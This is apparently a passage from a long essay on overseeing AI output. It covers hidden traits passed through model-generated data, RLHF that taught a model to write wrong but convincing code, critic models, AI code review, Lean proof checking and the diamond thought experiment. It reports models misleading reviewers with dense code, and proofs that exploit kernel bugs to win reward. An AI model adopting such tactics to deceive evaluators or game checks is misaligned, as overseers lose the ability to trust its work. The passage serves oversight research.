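A reviewer who checked these comparisons one at a time would find the original answers with their original votes. The bias comes from the missing 97%, which a reviewer of the final dataset does not see. Even if each vote is an honest judgment, the reward learned from them can favor something that no rater was asked about.

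An AI auditor read each prompt that SALVE recovered and made five guesses about how training had changed the model. For nearly all the models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which the auditor could usually identify the hidden trait. It almost never identified the trait from the random selection's prompts. But some runs on the biased data produced only generic prompts, such as advice to be playful and friendly, so a single run that reveals no trait does not show that a dataset is free of one.

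Preference labels may also carry a model's traits. Weckbecker and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Magistrali and colleagues in which hidden influence passed through binary preference labels. If this also happens with the automated judges that now supply many training labels, a judge could pass on its own traits through its labels.

### Ten generations of students

Developers sometimes train a model on another model's outputs and then use the new model to produce data for the next. Vo and colleagues tested whether a preference for owls would survive ten rounds of this. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-7B teacher on 90 examples that named owls, then had it write number lists. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, had that copy write the lists for the next one, and so on, so only the teacher was trained on text containing the word "owl".

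Across three such chains, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions that asked for an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. More than half of the drop came in the first round, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers.

The researchers also measured how far each model's activations had shifted toward those of the owl teachers. By the tenth generation, this shift was still about 57% of the teacher's. When they removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the shift remained on every question. When they added a tenth-generation student's shift to the original model, also without a system prompt, the model mentioned owls 18.9% of the time at the highest strength. A behavioral test run without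 the usual prompt would therefore have missed the preference that the students had kept.

These chains probably overstate how well traits survive in general. The eight teachers Vo and colleagues examined all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from about 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their lists passed. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, few of its lists passed the filter, and the preference disappeared.

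The activation measurement is also hard to use as a general safety check. Vo and colleagues built it from the owl teachers, which a developer looking for an unknown trait would not have. They also made directions from the original model alone, but to do this they had to know that the trait involved owls. By the tenth generation, the simplest of these directions no longer gave a clear signal in two of the three chains.

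## Model-written code reviewed with a critic model

Nobody can read the meaning of a list of numbers from an owl-loving teacher model, but someone who knows Python can read a program. Even so, ten minutes may not be enough to tell whether the program works. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how well people judge programs and written answers under such time limits, before and after a model was trained with human feedback.

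The programming problems came from APPS, a difficult benchmark with an average of 34 unit tests per problem. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They also saw the model's choice and its argument.

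| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct after training. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

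### What changed in the code

Before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some passed all of a student's three to five tests. The wrong programs also became harder to read, with more complicated branches and loops and fewer helper functions, which let a reader check one step at a time. Students who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. Many also looked first for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of those.

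In one example, the original model put the key step in a separate function, where students could easily find the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops with no helper functions. Its program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

The training reward explains part of this, because a model that learns to pass easy tests will often pass the ones a hurried reviewer writes. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human verdicts to fit a reward model for programming, so they modeled the reward on the behavior of people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. The correlation between this reward and the students' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the students'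 own verdicts.

### How false approvals become a training signal

Suppose a model writes wrong programs in two styles, and reviewers approve 29.6% of the readable ones and 47.9% of the dense ones. These are the rates from the experiment, borrowed for illustration. A rater compares one program of each style, picks the one they would approve, and chooses at random if they would approve both or neither. If the two verdicts are independent, the dense program wins with probability

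0.5 + (0.479 − 0.296)/2 = 0.5915

By the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.5915/0.4085), or about 0.37. If the model starts out using both styles equally often, training with β = 5 raises the share of its wrong programs written in the dense style to about 86%. These programs fail in either style, so the true gap is zero, and the dense style's higher score is a case of deceptive inflation.

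### A challenge to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code never gave the reward model the passage, so the reward model could reward correct answers only by luck. It gave the model being trained only the beginning of each passage, which left out the information needed to answer about 88% of the questions. The model could therefore learn to make its answers sound correct, but not to answer correctly.

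They repeated one of the two reading setups with full passages, a newer model and prompts that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, the opposite of the original result. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

Their doubts about the programming task are milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a strict length limit on the programs may have encouraged dense code. They would still be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect.

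In a reply printed with another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitated judges who have no time to check it. Some raters do work that way, but a developer would not normally train a model on questions it cannot answer, so the reading figures are poor evidence about ordinary training. The programming result is better evidence, though it comes from one small model and ten students, nine of whom made more mistakes after the model was trained.

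Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect wrong outputs. Their probe did little better than guessing on the models trained with human feedback, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Another approach is to help the person read. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that comments on specific passages of an answer. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir, and it checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT flagged that a user could bypass the check with a similarly named folder, or with a symbolic link, a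 file that redirects to another location.

A contractor who cannot find a bug may also be unable to tell whether a critique is right, so to train a critic, OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs themselves. They added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in review. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, OpenAI also asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

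The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on their own description. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it covered every serious problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. They also gave an overall rating. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and used it to train the critic.

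For the inserted bug, the contractor had the knowledge that informed oversight requires. Raters agreed with one another more when given a description of a known bug, and critics trained without the altered programs did much worse in automated evaluations. The method helps less with a critique's other claims, which the contractor still has to check.

### Finding more bugs or inventing fewer

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure to control this trade-off. At each step, the program makes the critic quote another passage of code and comment on it, generates several versions, and continues from the ones the reward model scores highest. This produces 28 candidate critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

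reward model score + k × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique scores 1.0 with two quoted passages, another scores 0.7 with five, and each passage adds k to the score. If k = 0.05, the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the shorter critique ranks higher. If k = 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.7, and the longer one does. OpenAI's usual setting gave about four comments per critique. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

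### Results for the critic, the person and the team

Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% of cases on code with inserted bugs. The raters did not know whether a model or a human had written each critique.

CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers were from the pool of contractors who supplied ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries. They accept that some people could surely outperform the models. The comparison is still the relevant one for training because OpenAI used these reviewers'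 judgments.

In the team condition, a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The researchers compared teams, people alone and critic models alone on bugs that raters had already caught once in ordinary ChatGPT data. Teams covered more of the serious problems than people alone, but no more than CriticGPT alone. They made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT, but more than people alone. The person helped mainly by removing bad comments, though some evidently got through.

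OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person checked the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who had no critique rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and a person who has just read a criticism may be more inclined to agree with it.

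The programs in these tests were mostly short, and real bugs can span many files. McAleese and colleagues also did not train a model on critic-assisted ratings, so their study does not show that finding the extra bugs leads to better code. They warn that a critic could add consistent biases of its own to the ratings.

### When AI help makes raters worse

A rater may accept a critic's comment because it sounds convincing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters given persuasive explanations might always defer to the AI, which would remove the benefit of having a human rater.

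*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI model with human raters on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. The model searched the web and judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people just those sentences and the model the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

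The researchers then gave different groups of raters different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, raters with this help were 64.0% accurate, about the same as the 61.5% for raters without help.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly canceled out. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments avoided the harm but did not help.

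With evidence alone, the combined system reached 91.3%. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all. Testing a critic only once, with new raters, could therefore mislead a developer about its long-term value.

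These results come from fact-checking, so they may not carry over exactly to code. CriticGPT gave its human partners finished criticisms, which resemble the fact-checking AI's reasoning and verdicts more than its raw evidence. For code, the closest thing to a quoted source may be an input that makes the program fail, because the reviewer can test it without trusting the critic.

### AI code review in everyday use

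By late 2025, an AI reviewer checked every pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code) at OpenAI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. In their tests, this access helped a GPT-5 model find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

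The priorities also changed. Developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so OpenAI accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for more reliable comments. A comment should appear only if its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, its expected value in minutes is 60p − 10 − 20(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 37.5%. A reviewer that posts only comments with positive expected value would not mention a bug it considers 30% likely. A review with no comments can therefore leave out suspected bugs, and Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on a clean review "a serious risk".

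During training, OpenAI prefers automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one reviewer for both purposes, because a model trained to pass its checks might learn overcautious or stylized habits that make the model's code harder to review.

As of October 2025, the system was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The figure was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for those written by people. The same underlying model writes and reviews the Codex changes, and the researchers take the similar rates as a sign that it has not learned to evade its own checks. But the rates cover only the problems that the reviewer raised, so they would not reflect any that the model missed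 as both writer and reviewer.

*The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found 84% of AI reviewers' comments useful, but four reviewers together passed only 41.5% of its tests. The paper attributes the low score to differences in what the reviewers looked at, which suggests that AI reviewers can write useful comments and still leave large gaps in coverage.

### More code than people can review

Companies are adopting automated review partly because human reviewers cannot keep up. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

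| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people were writing fewer comments on larger changes. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but somebody has to notice a fault before the change is reversed, and He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits, so its gain in output is probably larger than most firms would see.

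The pattern extends beyond one firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that human reviewers of open-source AI projects were writing fewer comments per line of code, whether or not a change showed signs of AI use. A survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling so many changes. Interviews suggested that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI review, which would make its benefits hard to see in survey data.

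Meta has gone further, according to the blog article *RADAR at Meta* (2026). Its automated review system, RADAR, reviewed more than 535,000 changes and let more than 331,000 into the company's code. These caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. RADAR considers how risky each change is, so much of the difference probably comes from which changes it approved.

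### Automated reviewers without the evidence

The information available to AI models matters more as they take over more reviewing. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared the same automated judges with and without the material an answer had to respect, such as a source document or a set of instructions. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its sources did not say. A judge given only this cautious reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was given the sources, it found the price range the assistant had missed.

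On 1,100 claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it (chance is 0.5). The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it scored far lower without the document than the cheapest did with it, as we would expect from Mahran's condition.

The judges did more harm when a model acted on their comments. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers to instructions with precise requirements, such as a length or format, and used a program to count how many requirements each revision met.

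| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Original answers, no revision | 84% |
| From a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of failures from the checking program | 90% |

When the judge had not seen the instructions, its comments led to 90 repairs and 331 new failures. Hiding the whole task from a judge is unusual, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test in which the judge saw the user's request but not the specific requirements. The share of requirements met still fell by eight percentage points. In a separate test on arithmetic problems, the judge's comments did no clear harm, but telling the model to revise without giving it any comments did a great deal of harm.

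Most of the numerical predictions the researchers drew from their theory failed, so their measurements deserve more weight than the theory. None of these tasks involved code, but the measurements fit OpenAI's experience with reviewers that saw only the changed lines. A coding agent that automatically applies such a reviewer's comments could break working code to fix problems that do not exist.

### What tests add, and what they miss

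Tests avoid some of these problems because they run the program, however hard its code is to read. Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their outputs were correct, which for programs meant passing every official test. The outputs became more accurate, and the remaining wrong ones misled people much less often. A simple scanning tool can also reveal characters that do not display on a reviewer's screen.

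A program can pass its tests and still be wrong on an input that nobody tried. The function for /safedir would pass two sensible tests, one checking that it opens a file inside the folder and one checking that it refuses to open a file in /etc. But it would also open a file in /safedir-old, because that path starts with the same letters. A third test would catch this mistake only if someone thought to try such a path.

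If a program fails on a fraction q of possible inputs, the chance that it passes n randomly chosen tests is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A program that fails on 1% of inputs would pass 34 random tests about 71% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 tests. This calculation is too optimistic if an attacker would look for those rare failures.

The tests people write are not a random sample, and training can make this matter. The dense program that passed 26.8% of its official tests would have had about a 2% chance of passing three chosen at random (0.268³ ≈ 0.02). Yet it passed all the tests that students wrote, probably because those tests were simple and training had rewarded success on simple tests. The researchers selected this example, but it illustrates why a test suite becomes less informative once a model has trained on similar tests.

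AI models can write more tests, but automatically generated tests often leave gaps in coverage, according to *Aletheia* (2026), a study of training methods for models that check code. For open-ended tasks, it is also hard to specify what a test should check. A proof checker can cover every possible input, but only for a property someone has stated precisely.

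## Mathematical proofs checked by software

A proof checker can establish a claim about every input to a program, whereas a test suite tries only a sample. Most recent mathematics by AI systems relies on a proof checker called Lean. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this.

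Human reviewers often cannot read the proofs themselves. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

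A reviewer can rely on a software-checked proof without reading it, so mathematics is a favorable case of the informed oversight problem. The system that found the proof may draw on far more knowledge than the reviewer has, but its output can include everything the software needs to check the proof.

### What the kernel accepts

A complete Lean theorem can fit on one line. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives this example:

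```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is 2 + 2 = 4, and the proof is the single word `rfl`, which tells the kernel that both sides are the same once it works out their definitions. Lean defines a natural number as either 0 or the successor S of another number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Addition has two rules:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

In outline, the kernel applies them like this:

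2 + 2 = 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

Both sides match, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, the left side would be one S short and the kernel would reject the proof.

A theorem with variables covers infinitely many cases. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, use the inequality between two kinds of average, which looks roughly like this:

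```
theorem means (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
  √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by sorry
```

The first line, up to its last colon, introduces two real numbers and assumes neither is negative. The second line states the conclusion. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning. A real proof could start from the fact that (√a − √b)² is never negative. Expanding the square gives a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0, which rearranges to the conclusion.

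Checking at this level of detail finds mistakes that expert readers miss. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is tens of thousands of pages long. According to Quanta Magazine, this work uncovered 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

AI-written proofs checked in Lean also have a good record so far. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Aaronson wrote on November 20 that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had.

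### Three conjectures and their readers

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It is that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can distinguish puzzles in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. It follows that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is just as hard as distinguishing these puzzles.

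Lean verified the proof, but people could hardly read it. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the new proofs. He quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how it could apply despite known impossibility results, and it scattered the key properties of one construction across many pages. Moshkovitz had OpenAI's Astra model gather these properties. She could see that the proof depended on a new and very strange recursive code, and she still thought there might be a more natural proof.

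On November 24, OpenAI settled a question about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual algorithm needs about N log N operations for N samples. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains the result for a standard model of computation in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. For any small ε above zero, the minimum number of operations lies between

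c × N × (log N)^(1/2) and C × N × (log N)^(1/2 + ε)

where c and C are constants. Lean checked both bounds, but OpenAI did not formalize a further result in the paper about multiplying polynomials.

Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt the formal proof on a home computer in about four hours and found no placeholders or added axioms. To test the setup, Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the checking software rejected the mismatch. Maier notes that this rebuild used Lean's standard kernel, not an independently written one. Maier also compared the formal statements with the paper, which no kernel can do, and found that they matched.

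People went further with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives this example:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and not at all otherwise, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture was that, however many bits there are, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree. As a consequence, quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary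 computers need.

PSI's system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford then studied the proof and wrote an exposition of it, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). The exposition organizes the proof into four main steps and connects them to earlier work. The researchers accepted weaker exponents than the original's to make the ideas clearer, and they used Anthropic's public models for help.

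In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he trusts the result because Lean certified the proof and experts understand it, although he did not yet understand it himself. He had reason to be careful. *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, also by Aaronson, recounts how two mathematicians withdrew an earlier proof after a reader found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. Lean would not have accepted that step without a valid argument for it.

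### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A kernel establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but the theorem may not mean what its readers think. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a deliberately faulty version of this conjecture.

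Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. Suppose someone writes the requirement that p and q add up to n as

(p + q) − n = 0

With ordinary subtraction, this is the same as p + q = n. With Lean's subtraction, it also holds whenever p + q is less than n, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upward. Karazoupis used an error of this kind, and all six kernels he tried accepted the proof. When he checked 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 gave the correct sum for only one. More kernels could not have caught the error, because the proof was valid and the fault was in the statement.

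Similar errors occur by accident. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of 26 Lean files that the website had presented as machine-verified. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Meta announced in May 2026 that it had formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the work was full of errors. The technology improved quickly after that, and experts were satisfied with Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September.

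Even a correct formal statement does not guarantee that the accompanying paper's argument is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. This mismatch does not undermine the theorem if its formal statement is correct, because any valid proof is enough. But readers who want to learn from the written argument cannot assume that Lean checked it.

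Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical text into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Their result applies to software that must resolve every ambiguity in any text. A person relying on one theorem needs to check only that its statement and the definitions behind it are right. Liehr and colleagues say that learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write proofs in it. They practiced by having a language model produce two translations of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and trying to identify the faulty one.

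### Extra axioms and faults in the kernel

A proof also relies on axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone who adds 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom can prove it immediately. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones, so an unexpected addition is easy to find.

Assumptions in the theorem's statement are harder to notice. If the theorem about averages also assumed that a was below zero, its assumptions would contradict each other, and the kernel would accept a proof of any conclusion. The list of axioms would look normal because the contradiction would be in the statement.

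Sonny made six small files, each with a different flaw, to see what would expose it. Three used misleading definitions or types and passed every automated check, so only someone who read the definitions could catch them. Listing the axioms exposed two others. A fresh run of the checker exposed the last, which had bypassed the kernel.

Even when a theorem is stated correctly and its proof uses only the usual axioms, the check is only as reliable as the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes that developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

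The false proof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel, because of an unrelated bug. An up-to-date version would have caught it. Another kernel, lean4lean, had copied the faulty part of the official kernel, so by Mahran's condition it could not have helped with this proof.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes the response. Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of these kernels under close human supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. That rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, though there could still be bugs in the software that compiles and runs it.

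These precautions matter for training as well as for mathematics. If developers reward a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof, the model gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for proving the theorem. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use the remaining faults to prove something false, but he saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof. Xena advises running some tests before trusting AI-written Lean code and notes that, as of mid-November, nobody had done so systematically for OpenAI's release. OpenAI had warned that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues", according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue of the papers.

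### Whether the result matters

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with proofs checked in Lean. Cryptographers designed lattice systems to withstand quantum computers, basing their security on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The main paper proves that a quantum computer can solve some of these problems much faster than experts had thought. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found the results and that Anthropic saw no risk to present-day security.

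A proof checker cannot determine whether anyone should change their encryption. That was the subject of CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. The attack applies to lattices built from k components of size n. For a fixed k, its running time is

n^(O(log n))

The O hides a constant that greatly affects the result at realistic sizes. The current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use n = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8. The formula would give 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, if the constant were 1, and 2¹⁰²⁴ if it were 16.

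With help from AI models, the cryptographers estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The theorem also describes what happens as n grows, whereas the standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by increasing k. The cryptographers therefore concluded that the attack does not currently threaten the standards and recommended that organizations continue moving to post-quantum systems. But they expect the attack to improve and want standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics.

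The Fourier result has even less practical effect. Maier estimates that, ignoring constants, a signal of a million samples would take about 20 operations per sample with the usual algorithm and about 4.5 with the best possible one. He adds that the model also leaves out the time spent moving data and reading memory, which dominates in real programs.

People can also misread a correct theorem. After PSI's announcement, a computer science professor told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only a kind of speedup that he and his colleagues already doubted, and that it does not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers.

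### STOC's rules for authors

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding them, a problem that no proof checker addresses. Such authors may be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. The organizers also feared getting too many papers. Previous editions drew about 800, and STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

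The 2027 rules are explicitly experimental. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each author may submit at most five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. An author must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* permit AI help with the slides but require a human author to give the talk, and they allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

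The video tests whether an author can explain the main ideas, which a Lean certificate cannot show. The test is limited because an author could rehearse an explanation without following every step of the proof, and reviewers do not have to watch. Having one committee member watch each video would take at least 555 hours in total, or between five and six hours for each of the 99 members. Under STOC's call for papers, clear writing also carries substantial weight, and the committee may reject an opaque paper without a full review. The Unique Games paper, as Moshkovitz described it, might have had trouble meeting that standard.

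### Why few tasks have so exact a specification

Mathematics suits automated checking because mathematical objects are fully specified by their definitions. A formal theorem about prime numbers can use the same definition of a prime as every other theorem, and once the theorem is stated correctly, a proof that passes the check shows that it is true.

Software specifications are harder to complete. If a specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input, and it needs another clause if the program has to finish quickly. Similarly, someone writing a rule that a program may open only files inside /safedir has to decide whether the program may follow a link in that folder to a file elsewhere.

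For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write the specification. It would have to define a realistic photograph in terms of pixel values, or a suitable reply to an angry caller in terms of sound waves. Developers can automatically check some requirements, such as a word limit, but a model can meet them and still give the caller a bad answer.

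## A thought experiment in which every observation looks right

When nobody can specify a task exactly, a developer might instead ask the AI system what it has worked out about the result. But it is hard to train the system to answer honestly when nobody can check its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem with a story about a diamond.

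The diamond sits in a vault, and an AI system operates the vault's cameras, locks and other machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and their judgments train a reward model. The system then searches for the plan whose predicted footage scores highest.

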